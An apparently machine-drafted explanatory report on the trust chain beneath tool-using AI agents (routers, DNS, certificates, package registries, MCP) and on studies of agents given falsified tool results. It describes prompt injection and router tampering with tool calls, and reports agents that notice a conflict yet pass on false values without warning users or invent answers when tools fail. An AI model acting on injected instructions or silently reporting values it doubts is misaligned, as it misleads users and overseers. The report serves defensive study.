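# Trusting the infrastructure beneath tool-using AI agents

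## How a tool call travels and what the agent takes on trust

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model receives a task, outputs a request for an action such as a web search or a shell command, receives the result and selects the next step. Tools are the programs and services that carry out these actions. After training, an agent gets almost all its new information about the world from tool results.

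An agent relies on systems between the model and its tools that it did not choose and usually cannot inspect. The domain name system (DNS) turns a name such as example.org into a network address. Certificates let programs verify a server's identity, public registries hold software packages, and relays carry traffic to the company that runs the model. Engineers built most of these systems for people and ordinary programs, and gave them defences. How well those defences protect an agent, which reads text and acts on it, depends on what each one checks.

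### The agent loop

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes tool use as a contract. The developer tells the model which tools exist and what shape their inputs and outputs take. The model only writes a structured request (the tool call), and software executes it. The software then sends the model the original messages, the tool call and the result, and repeats the process until the model stops requesting tools.

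Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes a format in which a tool call consists mainly of an identifier, the name of the tool and an input, such as San Francisco as the location for a weather tool. The result repeats the identifier, which matches the result to the call but does not establish who produced it. The result can also include content, such as the string "15 degrees", and an error flag. The format has no field for the address of the server that answered, the certificate it presented or a signature on the data.

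Most tools run on the developer's side. Anthropic runs a few, such as web search, on its own servers, so the network connections start there and the developer gets a record of what ran and what it returned.

### One request from end to end

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to check whether version 2.3.0 of examplelib, an invented Python library, has a known security flaw and, if it does, to install the fixed release. The agent has one tool that queries a service that publishes security advisories and another that runs shell commands. Nobody interferes at any point.

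Many coding agents send their model traffic through an API router, a relay between the agent and one or more model providers. Developers use routers to manage keys, switch between models, cut costs and fall back to another provider when one fails, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026). The agent's software connects to the router over TLS, which encrypts the connection and checks the server's certificate. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that the router ends that TLS session, picks a provider account, attaches the account's credential and opens a second session to the provider. Both connections are encrypted, but the router holds the whole exchange as readable text. The agent's software has checked that it reached the router, but it assumes that the router passes everything on unchanged and cannot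 tell the provider's exact response from a substitute.

It is a little unclear how common this arrangement is. In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, a routing service. They found 25 interactive agents or front ends where a custom endpoint would make sense, and 23 of these accepted the user's own credentials or a custom endpoint. Those 23 could sit behind a relay of the user's choosing, but probably fewer do.

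The model's reply contains a tool call, a query about examplelib 2.3.0. The agent's software can check that the tool exists and that the arguments fit the tool's schema, which defines the permitted fields and types. It may also prompt the developer for approval, but it assumes that the model generated the call.

**The advisory tool looks up a name.** The operating system asks a DNS resolver for the service's address. An ordinary lookup checks little more than that the response matches the question, so the tool takes the address on trust for the moment.

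**The tool opens a TLS connection to that address.** The server presents a certificate, which a certificate authority (CA) creates by using a digital signature to bind a name to a public key (Shirey, 2007, *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*). The tool's networking library checks that the certificate covers the name it asked for, that its signatures lead back to a CA on a stored list, that it has not expired and that the server holds the matching private key. This normally catches a wrong DNS answer too, because a server at the wrong address should have no valid certificate for the name. The agent still takes on trust that no CA on the list has issued a certificate to the wrong party. Xie and colleagues designed a system to protect agents from hostile routers, but even they take the public CAs as a trusted root and leave wrongly issued certificates outside their model.

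**The service replies** that versions before 2.3.1 have a flaw and that 2.3.1 fixes it. TLS protects the reply in transit. The tool parses the reply and may check it against a schema, but the schema check only establishes that the "fixed version" field holds a string, so a wrong value such as "2.2.0" would also pass. The tool relies on the service's database being correct and not having been tampered with.

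When the model asks to install a package, the agent's software runs pip, Python's standard installer, which fetches the package from PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Pip verifies the registry's certificate by default, according to its documentation page *HTTPS Certificates*. But according to another page, *Secure installs*, the default settings include no checks against remote tampering, and an installation can run arbitrary code from the package. By the time the agent reads that the installation succeeded, that code may already have run with whatever permissions the agent has.

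Each PyPI download link comes with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, and pip checks the file against it. But the hash comes from the same remote source as the file, so pip's maintainers consider it protection against corrupted downloads but not against tampering. A project can instead keep its own list of hashes. The maintainers write in their guide to repeatable installs, in a copy held by the Linux distribution Debian, that local hashes protect against a compromise of PyPI or the certificate chain, whereas fixing only the version number means trusting both.

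Local hashes help most with software that a project already has. In the examplelib case, the project has never used 2.3.1, so its list most likely has no hash for that version. Somebody has to add one, and if they copy it from the registry on the day of the upgrade, the new entry is only as trustworthy as the registry was that day.

The installer's output then goes back to the model, which writes its answer to the developer. The conversation has now crossed the router six times, three in each direction. The advisory reply has crossed it twice, because every new request repeats the earlier messages.

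### What reaches the model

Very little of this work leaves a trace in the text that the model reads.

| Step | What the software handles | What the model reads when the step succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Model traffic | The router's address and certificate, the provider account | Nothing about the route |
| Name lookup | The resolver's answer, a network address | Nothing |
| TLS connection | The certificate, its issuer, its expiry date | Nothing |
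| Advisory query | Status code, headers, body of the reply | The body, or the part that the tool passes on |
| Installation | Download link, hashes, package file, any signature | The installer's printed output |

If the certificate check fails, the tool can return an error message and the model can react to it. If the check passes or never takes place, the tool reports nothing about it, so a tool whose developer switched off certificate verification returns the same "fixed in 2.3.1" as one that verifies everything. An agent with a shell could fetch the certificate and inspect it, but the certificate's details would arrive as another tool result, along much the same path. Inspecting them helps only if whoever altered the first result did not also alter the second.

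### Authenticity, integrity and truth

Authenticity, integrity and truth are properties of a tool result that are easy to confuse. The advisory service's reply is authentic if the service sent it. The reply has integrity if it arrived as sent, so that the tool received "2.3.1" when the service wrote "2.3.1". It is true if what it says matches the facts, which here means that release 2.3.1 removes the flaw.

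Shirey's glossary defines authenticity as "the property of being genuine and able to be verified and be trusted". Under its guidance, internet standards should not use "authenticate" for showing that data has not changed or for proving that a fact is accurate. Certificates are used to check authenticity, and TLS and local hashes to check integrity. Nothing on the path of the examplelib request checks whether the reply is true. If an employee of the advisory service types the wrong version number, the reply is authentic and intact but still wrong. An anonymous forum post can be accurate even though readers can't verify who wrote it.

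Good records do not close this gap either. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on tracing what agents do. It separates the evidence that supports a conclusion from the events that led to it, and points out that a tool output can influence a decision without justifying it. A log might show that the agent installed 2.3.1 because the advisory reply named that version, but it would not show whether the agent should have trusted the reply.

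### Falsified results and prompt injection

A falsified result is a well-formed tool result that someone other than its proper source has changed or invented. The employee's typing error does not count, although it would look the same to the model.

Most public discussion of attacks on agents concerns prompt injection, which differs from an attack on the infrastructure. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in data that the agent reads, such as a sentence on a web page telling it to ignore its task and send a file somewhere. The attack works when the model treats that data as a command. The page itself may be authentic and intact, since the attacker may own it or have posted a comment on it.

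A falsified tool result can mislead an agent without containing any command. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) took correct tool results and changed only the part that bore on the answer. For example, a search about Germany's chancellor returned the former chancellor Olaf Scholz, with the surrounding text rewritten to fit. For a tool that runs code, they replaced the printed number with a different one. The 14 models they tested often passed the false value on to the user.

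The two problems call for different defences. A filter that searches tool results for instructions can catch an injected web page, but it can't catch an advisory reply that names 2.2.0 instead of 2.3.1, because that reply contains no instructions. Even a model that always ignored commands in data would install the wrong release, since it would be doing what the developer asked on the basis of a false fact.

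### Local and remote tool servers

The advisory tool could be a function inside the agent's own software, but developers increasingly connect tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic proposed in November 2024. Kong, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* that hundreds of companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, announced support within months. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits when it released a new version of the standard in July 2026.

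The Model Context Protocol project calls the AI application the host. The host creates one client for each tool server, and the client requests the server's list of tools, each with a name, description and input schema. The model picks a tool from the combined list, and the host routes the call to the right server and returns the result. Clients communicate with servers on the same machine through standard input and output, and with remote servers over HTTP.

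Whether the tool server is local or remote affects which of the earlier checks apply. A client connects to a local server without a name lookup or certificate, so trust depends on how the server program was installed, often from a package registry. The local server may also call an online service, which involves all the steps described above. A remote server uses DNS and TLS, and adds an operator whose sources the agent cannot see. For the examplelib query, a certificate would then show that the reply came from the tool server, but not whether the server ever queried the advisory service.

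The standard's current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), separates requirements ("must") from recommendations ("should"). Servers must sanitise their outputs and, where a tool declares an output schema, must return structured results that fit it. Clients should check results against the schema and validate them before passing them to the model, but they are not required to. Clients must treat a tool's annotations, the optional properties that describe its behaviour, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but each client has to decide which servers to trust. Names are little help in that decision, since two servers may each offer a tool called "search", and the specification warns that even a server's own name may not be unique.

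### Changing the answer and changing the request

Someone on the path can alter the model's requests as well as the information sent to it. Luo and colleagues divide a model's response into the text that the developer reads and the field that the agent's software executes. In tool use, the executed field determines what happens next. If the model asks for examplelib 2.3.1 but the call arrives naming a different package, the software installs the different package. Xie and colleagues point out that the agent executes the tampered version, and that the harm depends on what its tools can reach. A coding agent's shell commands run with the same permissions as the developer who started it.

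A model may catch a falsified result because it reads the result before acting on it. It might notice that 2.2.0 is older than the version it is supposed to replace, or query a second source. A more careful model does not help against an altered call, because the change comes after the model has made the correct choice. Any check has to be in the software that executes the call, or rely on a signature that the provider attaches before the call leaves its servers.

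An advisory service or a tool server on its own can tamper only with results. A router sits between the agent's software and the model, so both tool calls and results pass through it. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Agent Is Mine* that no provider enforces cryptographic integrity on that path. A router can therefore alter an honest advisory reply on its way to the model, even after the reply has reached the developer's machine intact and passed every check there.

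## What models do when a tool result is false

If a router changes the fixed version in the advisory reply to 2.2.0, the harm depends on whether the model notices the change and what it does next. Since 2024 researchers have studied this by giving models deliberately wrong tool results with no error message. Models usually react to failures that come with an error message, but they often accept a wrong value that looks plausible. They rarely tell the user, even when they mention a problem in their reasoning.

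### A broken calculator

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) gave five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, simple arithmetic problems along with the output of a deliberately broken calculator. The output had a wrong digit, magnitude or sign. The models tended to copy the wrong number and invent a justification for it. Accuracy fell as much as 47% below what the same models achieved with no calculator. A short disclaimer that the tool could be wrong raised accuracy by up to 30%, which made the problem look easy to fix.

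The test was easy in some respects. Sun and colleagues pasted the calculator's output into the question and asked for a single answer, so the model only had to judge one number. An agent on a long task has to spot the wrong value among many correct ones.

### How often agents pass on a false value

The most detailed evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, whose 14 models used three tools:

- **Web search.** Agents answered 418 factual questions with searches of their own choosing. Another model wrote a fixed wrong answer into the search results.
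- **A sub-agent**, meaning a second language model to which the agent delegates work. Agents asked it to summarise papers and novels, and each summary contained one false headline claim.
- **A code executor**, which runs programs that the agent writes. Agents used it to evaluate arithmetic expressions, and it multiplied or divided every printed number by a factor between 1.01 and 2. In half of the problems it also flipped the sign.

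Yang and colleagues report two measures. The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the agent's final answer uses the false content, counting only runs in which that content reached the agent. The override rate is the same share, but only for questions that the model answers correctly without a tool in at least two of three attempts. A high adoption rate alone doesn't show bad judgement, because an agent has little choice but to believe a result about something it doesn't know. A high override rate is stronger evidence of bad judgement, because the model could have answered correctly without the tool.

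| Tool | Mean adoption rate | Mean override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Models varied widely around these averages. In web search, adoption of false answers ranged from 41.1% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 83.4% for GPT-5.4 nano. GPT-5.4 nano solved 93.6% of the arithmetic problems unaided, but when the tool returned a wrong result, it gave up the right answer on 60.2% of the problems it could solve. A model that resists false results from one tool may still accept them from another. Muse Glimmer 30B adopted only 4.9% of the wrong numbers from the code executor but 67.7% of the false search answers.

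Models took some account of plausibility. When the search results gave an absurd answer taken from an unrelated question, such as "11" for the German chancellor, mean adoption dropped to 12.6%. Agents adopted 56.3% of wrong numbers that kept the correct sign, but only 14.7% of those with the sign flipped. They were also fooled far less often on addition (13.0%) than on logarithms (57.1%), where few models can quickly tell that a result is wrong. This makes defence harder, because an attacker can choose the value and will presumably choose a plausible one.

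Many of the 14 models are small or cheap, so Yang and colleagues repeated the search test on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These models adopted the false answer in 48.9% to 59.3% of runs, with override rates between 33.3% and 40.0%. These results are better than the main group's average but far from safe. They are also rough, because each model answered only 90 questions, once each. For Claude Sonnet 5, the 95% interval for the override rate runs from 13.6% to 54.5%.

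The problem persisted in harder tasks, although adoption was sometimes lower than in the main tests, at 58.9% for multi-step search questions and 21.5% for arithmetic word problems. In another test, six models had to look up a literary fact and then use it in a calculation. They got more than 98% of the answers right when the tools returned true results, but between 19.8% and 26.2% when both tools returned false ones. When agents answered multiple-choice questions about long documents from a sub-agent's reading report, the override rate reached 91.9%. This rate probably overstates the problem, because the models answered only 40.3% of these four-option questions correctly without the report, so some of the correct answers they abandoned must have been lucky guesses.

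### Noticing a problem and saying nothing

A model that passes on a false value may have missed the problem, or may have noticed it and carried on. To tell which, Yang and colleagues examined reasoning traces, the text that some models write before they answer. Two Qwen models provide their full traces. The smaller one adopted a wrong number from the code executor in 355 runs, and the larger one did so in 173. The traces mention a conflict in 87.9% and 96.0% of these runs, respectively, and include the correct value in 73.0% and 64.2%, though the final answer gives the wrong one. The smaller model did not warn the user in any of these runs, and the larger one did so in 12.

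GPT-5.4 mini and nano mentioned a conflict far less often, in 4.1% to 14.6% of the traces that Yang and colleagues could read. But OpenAI provides only summaries of its models' reasoning, so it is hard to tell whether the models noticed fewer conflicts or the summaries omitted them.

Across all 14 models, 4.2% of the answers that relied on false search or code results included a warning. Most of these warnings came from Muse Glimmer 30B, which gave one in about half of its search runs. Without that model, the rate is 1.5%.

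*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often agents react to a fault. In 1,920 trials, six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families did multi-step tasks such as trading shares or booking travel. In most trials the test software introduced a single fault. The loud faults were a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter, each with an explicit error message. The quiet fault was a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list missing one item.

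Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with a loud fault and in 58.8% of trials with a quiet one. They reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the call had worked properly. The 58.8% therefore somewhat overstates how often agents detected quiet faults, because some would have reported a problem even if the call had worked.

The three loud faults call for different responses, yet agents detect them at rates within a percentage point of each other. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message and pay much less attention to the content. Someone who falsifies a result has no reason to include an error message, so agents may miss the falsification.

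In Kraishan's tests, models with extended reasoning flagged 9.3 percentage points fewer faults than their counterparts without it, although they changed their next step more often. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that reasoning made both sizes of Qwen model less likely to adopt plausible false values with every tool. Both findings can be right because the studies measured different things. Kraishan counted what agents wrote just after the fault, so an agent that noticed the fault but didn't mention it was counted as having missed it, whereas Yang and colleagues counted final answers.

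A false result will often contradict something else the agent has read, and this contradiction may be the only visible sign of tampering. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 17 models handle such conflicts and other reasons to stop. It pairs each task that the agent should carry out with a nearly identical one that it should not. In one example, a file's metadata gives 2024 as the approved version of a policy, while a registry gives 2025.

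An agent scores only if it handles both versions of a task correctly. Conflicting evidence was the hardest of the eight categories, with an average of 28%, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, reached 40%. Among tasks where the reason to stop emerged during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had already seen that reason in a tool result. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

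### When deference is reasonable

A model is often right to defer to a tool over its own memory, because training data goes out of date and a Python interpreter is better at logarithms than any model. In the search test, adoption was appropriately higher for facts that change quickly (76.6%) than for facts that never change (59.7%). How far a model should defer depends on the tool's reliability and the model's initial confidence.

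Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should change a probability. For example, a question may have two possible answers, A and B. The model is 95% sure of A, but the tool returns B. Either the tool is right and B is true, or the tool is wrong and A is true.

If the tool is right 99.9% of the time, the first possibility has probability 0.05 × 0.999 = 0.04995 and the second 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.00095. The probability of B is then

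0.04995 / (0.04995 + 0.00095) ≈ 0.98

The model should switch to B and be about 98% sure of it. If the tool is right only 90% of the time, the same sum gives

(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.045 / 0.140 ≈ 0.32

Now B is only about 32% likely, so the model should keep its own answer. The two answers are equally likely when the tool is right 95% of the time, which matches the model's confidence in its own answer.

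The agent can't tell which case it is in, because it receives the same letter B either way. Past experience with the tool is not much help, because it doesn't show whether somebody is interfering today. Suppose the tool is right 99.9% of the time when left alone, but there is a 1% chance that someone has replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model should then be only about 83% sure of B. If the chance of tampering is 5%, it should be only about 50% sure. A small chance of tampering is therefore enough to cancel the tool's advantage, but the model has nothing from which to estimate that chance. Certificate and hash checks could inform the estimate, but their results don't appear in the text the model reads.

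A high override rate therefore does not prove that a model is irrational. The researchers made the tools wrong every time, and the models behaved as they should with tools that are nearly always right. It is harder to excuse a model for accepting "11" as the name of a chancellor, or for not mentioning that the tool's answer conflicts with its own. Even a model that is rightly 98% sure of the tool's answer has a 2% chance of being wrong, and it can mention the conflict in one sentence.

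The examplelib case is harder still, because the model has no independent information about which release fixes a recent flaw. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) tested a similar situation by asking Claude Opus 5 to give the colour code of an invented item or abstain. The conversation contained only one code for the item, which was false in the main trials and correct in some others. When a tool result stated a false code, the model adopted it in 14 of 24 trials, but in only 7 of 24 when the test was repeated four days later, so such rates can vary considerably between runs.

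Adopting the code may not have been a mistake, since the record was the model's only evidence. In a separate run, Bronder gave the model a second tool for checking codes, which gave accurate results. The model used it in all 144 conversations and never adopted a false code.

The evidence is mixed on whether models trust tool results because of the format they arrive in. In Bronder's final experiment, Claude Opus 5 adopted a false code from a tool result in 57 of 60 trials and from ordinary text announced in the prompt in 60 of 60. Yang and colleagues likewise found little difference in the six models they compared, which adopted false search results from a tool 75.4% of the time and the same kind of material supplied by the user 77.4% of the time.

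The code executor was an exception. Models adopted 40.2% of wrong numbers when they came from the executor, but only 1.8% when they came from the user. The tool version of the prompt also told models to use the executor, which may explain some of the gap. If so, an instruction that many developers routinely include makes agents easier to deceive.

### Worse than no tool

An agent with a bad tool could in principle ignore it and do as well as an agent with no tool. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, tested whether agents do this. They kept the prompt, the available actions and the number of steps the same, and changed only whether a tool call returned correct material, misleading material or nothing useful.

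On questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o both did much worse with persistently misleading tool results than with none. Qwen2.5-7B's F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100, was 44.8 with correct results, 22.3 with none and 4.7 with misleading ones. GPT-4o scored 65.8, 52.7 and 2.8 in the same conditions.

These figures need some care because the models date from 2024 and the misleading search results were genuine paragraphs about the wrong subject, not false statements. GPT-4o used almost all of its eight permitted steps in this condition, so it probably lost many points through fruitless searches rather than by relying on false information. In a small test that comes closer to falsification, a calculator shifted whole-number results by roughly 10%. Qwen2.5-7B solved 14% of the problems with these altered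 results, 52% without calculator results and 83% with correct ones.

The effect depended heavily on whether the false results continued. When only the first search misled Qwen2.5-7B and later searches worked normally, its score recovered to 39.1. An agent may therefore recover from one bad web page. A compromised router is more dangerous because it can falsify every result in the conversation, including those that would have corrected the first.

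Zhang and colleagues also tried a filter that accepted a result only if repeated queries gave consistent answers. At high levels of corruption, it rejected nearly all the bad results for Qwen2.5-7B but improved performance only a little, and it made Llama-3.1-8B perform worse. Once the filter has removed a result, the agent is left with the information it already had. In the examplelib case it had none, so the best available outcome is for the agent to stop and report that it could not find the fixed version.

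### Changing the question

A relay can also alter the text that goes to the model before any tool is involved. In *Injecting Falsehoods*, Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues (2025) simulated an intermediary that adds text to questions the model had previously answered correctly. On average, adding a misleading instruction led to wrong answers 55.3% of the time, compared with 42.9% for a false statement on the subject of the question and 26.3% for a statement about something unrelated.

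The false statement is the closest equivalent to a falsified tool result, and its effect varied greatly between models. GPT-4o, the largest model in the test, still answered 93.4% of one set of trivia questions correctly, while Phi-3.5-mini answered only 30.8% correctly. All seven models are now old and most are small, so the averages are weak evidence about current models.

Fastowski and colleagues propose to detect tampering from the model's uncertainty, which they compute from the probabilities it assigns to the words it produces. This works best for misleading instructions, which made every model noticeably less certain. False statements are harder to detect. Phi-3.5-mini was the model they misled most often, but its uncertainty did not rise and in some tests fell slightly. This makes sense, because a model that accepts a false statement has support for its answer.

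### Prompts, labels and training

Yang and colleagues tested whether telling a model to be careful helps, using three instructions on six models. The first instruction, to verify conflicting results with further tool calls, lowered adoption from 75.4% to 70.0% in search, from 39.0% to 35.2% with the sub-agent and from 40.2% to 30.4% with the code executor. Accuracy stayed about the same when tool results were not falsified.

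Telling models to compare results with their prior knowledge cut adoption of false results further in search (67.6%) and with the sub-agent (29.3%). But it also made models discount correct results, and accuracy with honest search fell from 94.2% to 90.9%. Telling models to disclose conflicts had the smallest effect on adoption.

A few models account for much of the improvement. With the code executor, the verification prompt lowered GPT-5.4 nano's adoption of false results by 29.1 points and left Gemma 4 31B's unchanged. The test also realistically returned the same false answer when an agent repeated exactly the same search, so a second attempt could help only if the agent approached the problem differently.

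Kraishan found that a similar instruction, which asked the agent to check briefly whether each result was what it expected, barely changed detection of quiet faults. The rate was 59.6% with the instruction and 60.6% without it. This test covered one sentence and two Claude models, so it doesn't show whether prompting in general helps. Kraishan suggests that Sun and colleagues' disclaimer worked better because their models judged a single output on request, while Kraishan's agents had to notice the anomaly in the middle of a task.

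Labels are another option that is easy to add. Yang and colleagues attached reliability labels to false search results and told models to consider them. Models adopted 75.4% of the false answers with no label, 74.9% with a "High" label and 70.3% with a "Low" label. Only "Low" clearly reduced adoption, and models still adopted most of the false answers that carried it. When the label named a source (Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X), adoption was between 71.1% and 72.4%, so the choice of source made little difference.

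Bronder's results for Claude Opus 5 are no better. The model adopted the false record in 15 of 24 trials when extra metadata marked it as unchecked, and in 14 of 24 without the metadata. But the model used correct records less often with the metadata, giving the right code in 3 of 12 trials, compared with 11 of 12 without it.

An attacker who can change 2.3.1 to 2.2.0 in a tool result can also change a label sent with it from "Low" to "High". A label could help against an attacker only if the agent's own software attached it after checking something the attacker does not control.

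Further training did not do much either. Yang and colleagues trained three open models on web-search tasks in several ways:

- Fine-tuning on examples that included agents resisting false results backfired in two of the three. GPT-OSS-20B's adoption rate rose from 68.8% to 78.6%.
- Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, lowered adoption in all three models, but by 4.7 points at most.
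- Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers whether or not the tool was honest lowered adoption in one model and raised it in the other two.

These were small experiments, and a developer with more data and computing power might do better.

Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of three models just after the first code result. It separated false results from correct ones almost perfectly, even though the models went on to adopt many of the false ones. The activations therefore seem to contain the information needed to detect a false result. The researchers then tried to make the models use it through steering, which adds a correction to the activations while the model writes its answer. A mild correction made Qwen3-30B adopt fewer false results and answer more accurately. The other two models also adopted fewer false results, but their accuracy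 did not improve similarly. A strong correction reduced accuracy in all three models, even when the tool returned correct results. Nobody has yet found a dependable way to make models use what their activations contain about false results.

### Warning the model or withholding the result

The newest test of frontier models suggests that the problem lies outside the model. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, asked agents how many records in a catalogue met two or three conditions. In the main type of fault, the catalogue's interface silently ignored one of the conditions and returned a well-formed count that was too high. Repeating the query gave the same count. Seven open models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of runs with a fault, and three versions of GPT-5.6 did so in 70.2%.

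More careful reading could not have saved them, because a bare number offers nothing to be suspicious of. Extra queries can expose the fault, though. The number of human samples plus the number of non-human samples must equal the number of all samples, and if it does not, something is wrong with the service. Dip and colleagues had the agent's software run this check automatically and compared what happened next in the seven open models:

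- With a warning that the result had failed the check, agents still gave a wrong count in 70.1% of runs.
- With the warning and a prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined", the figure was 18.2%, though it ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model.
- When the software withheld the count, it was 1.7%. For the GPT-5.6 models it was 0.5%.

Agents noticed the warnings. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. They still gave the number, apparently because they thought the task required one. This fits the Qwen traces in which the model states the right value before giving the wrong one. It also explains why permission to abstain helps so much, though only when agents have evidence to act on. Without the check, the same permission changed almost nothing.

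When a result was withheld, the agents mostly reported that they could not determine the count instead of finding it. Software that withholds a result must also control what the agent says afterwards, because agents sometimes invent an answer when a tool fails. They did so in 6% to 26% of the faulty runs in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026).

The check is also better at catching bugs than attacks. A bug breaks the arithmetic because nobody designed it to keep the counts consistent, but an attacker who controls the replies could make all three counts agree. Dip and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot detect a fault that passes its checks.

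### From the test harness to real infrastructure

In all these experiments, the researchers altered text inside their own test software rather than hijacking a domain name, replacing a package or taking over a router. This makes little difference to the model, since the same false text would reach it in the same form. But the experiments cannot show how often a real attacker would deliver a false result, or how much of the agent's information that attacker would control.

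Yang and colleagues excluded any rewritten search result that still contained the correct answer, so their agents saw no accurate results. That resembles an attack by someone who controls the search service or a router. An attacker who controls only one website would have to compete with several accurate results on the same page, so the headline figure of 68.0% is probably too high for that case.

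The evidence on the strongest models is also limited. It comes mainly from the 90 search questions, the counting task, the colour codes and the paired tasks on when to stop, and developers have since released stronger models. Still, the results give little reason to expect the problem to disappear by itself. In the counting task, even a better model could not have told from the reply that anything was wrong.

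Some false results already occur outside the laboratory. Dip and colleagues sent plausible but slightly wrong requests to 15 public research services, for example with a misnamed filter or a typo in a date. Eleven failed silently in at least one way. Ten ignored a wrong filter name and returned the count for the whole collection, up to 691 times too high, with a success status code. An agent that gets a filter name wrong on one of these ten services will therefore receive a well-formed false answer from a genuine server, over a properly encrypted connection, with no attacker involved.

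## DNS and certificates: how an agent reaches the right server

The research services that ignored a misnamed filter were genuine, but a false result can also come from the wrong server. DNS gives a tool the server's address, and a certificate lets the tool check which server answered. DNS is fairly easy to subvert and certificates are harder, so an agent's protection against a wrong server depends mostly on its tools checking certificates properly.

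### From a name to a server

Suppose the advisory service in the examplelib request is named advisories.example.org. The tool passes the name to the operating system, which first checks a local file and its recent lookups. If it finds nothing there, it queries a recursive resolver, a server that searches DNS for other machines. The resolver usually belongs to an internet provider, an employer or a cloud host, though some people choose a public one such as Cloudflare's 1.1.1.1.

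The resolver works through the name from right to left. A root server refers it to the servers for .org, and those refer it to the authoritative server for example.org, which holds the domain's official records and returns the address. The resolver sends the address to the tool's machine and keeps a copy, often for minutes or hours. If the copy is false, every machine that looks up the name through that resolver before it expires gets the false address.

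Routers then carry the tool's traffic to the address. The networks that make up the internet use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to each other which blocks of addresses they can reach, and the basic protocol cannot check whether an announcement is true.

An attacker who takes over a resolver, or the office router that forwards DNS queries to it, can send its users to any address. Breaking into the domain owner's account at the registrar, the company that sold the domain, affects more users because that account controls which servers are authoritative for the domain. If the attacker replaces those servers with their own, every resolver will soon be fetching the attacker's records.

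An attacker can sometimes receive an agent's requests without breaking into anything. Once a domain's registration lapses, anybody can buy the name, and an agent's configuration may still list a tool server there. A tool can also have the correct address but reach the wrong machine, because a network that falsely announces a block of addresses can attract traffic meant for them.

### What DNSSEC, encrypted DNS and route validation protect

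Ordinary DNS messages travel as plain text. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains that anyone on the path can change a reply without either end noticing. About 60% of queries to 1.1.1.1 are still sent as plain text.

Encrypted DNS sends the same messages through a TLS connection, either directly (DNS over TLS) or inside web traffic (DNS over HTTPS). This stops others from reading or altering the messages, but only between the device and the resolver. The resolver can still return a false address, either because its operator is dishonest or because it received a false record from elsewhere.

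DNSSEC protects the records themselves. The domain's owner signs them, the operator of the level above signs to confirm the owner's key, and the chain of signatures leads up to a key for the DNS root. A resolver that checks the signatures can reject a forged record, however it arrived. DNSSEC does not protect domains whose owners have not signed their records. Most devices also leave the checking to the resolver, so DNSSEC gives them little protection from an untrustworthy resolver. Someone who controls the registrar account can replace the domain's keys or turn DNSSEC off.

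Route validation helps networks reject false BGP announcements. Under RPKI, the holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed statement of which network may announce it, and other networks can discard announcements that conflict. The usual check covers only the network at the end of the announced path, so an attacker can evade it by claiming to be one step away from the rightful network. The false route looks longer than the real one, so it tends to attract only networks near the attacker.

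The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate authorities and browser makers that writes the rules for public certificates, takes a similar view of RPKI. Its *Ballot SC067v3* (2024) states that RPKI can reduce the risk of worldwide diversions, but that local diversions in which another network announces exactly the same address block as the rightful one remain a significant threat.

### What a valid certificate proves

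Before a certificate authority (CA) issues a certificate, the applicant has to show that it controls the domain name. Typically, the CA generates a random value and the applicant puts it in the domain's DNS records or at an agreed place on its website. If the CA finds the value, it signs a certificate that ties the name to the applicant's public key. The most basic certificates involve no check on who the applicant is. Other types also name an organisation, but a tool's networking library normally compares only the domain name.

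If the certificate authority checked properly, a valid certificate shows that the applicant controlled the domain name at the time of the check. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) calls certificates "representations of a point in time state of reality". The domain may have changed owners since, or someone may have stolen the private key.

A certificate does not show that the operator is honest, that nobody has broken into the server or that the content is true. Mutual TLS, in which the client also presents a certificate, would not change this, because it only adds a way for the server to identify the client.

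However, a certificate does stop most attacks that rely on DNS alone. Suppose a compromised office router sends the advisory tool to an attacker's machine. A certificate for some other name won't match the name the tool requested. The attacker can copy the real certificate, which is public, but can't prove possession of its private key. The attacker should also fail to get a new certificate from a CA, because the CA does its own lookups from its own network, which the office router can't influence. The tool therefore ends the connection and reports an error.

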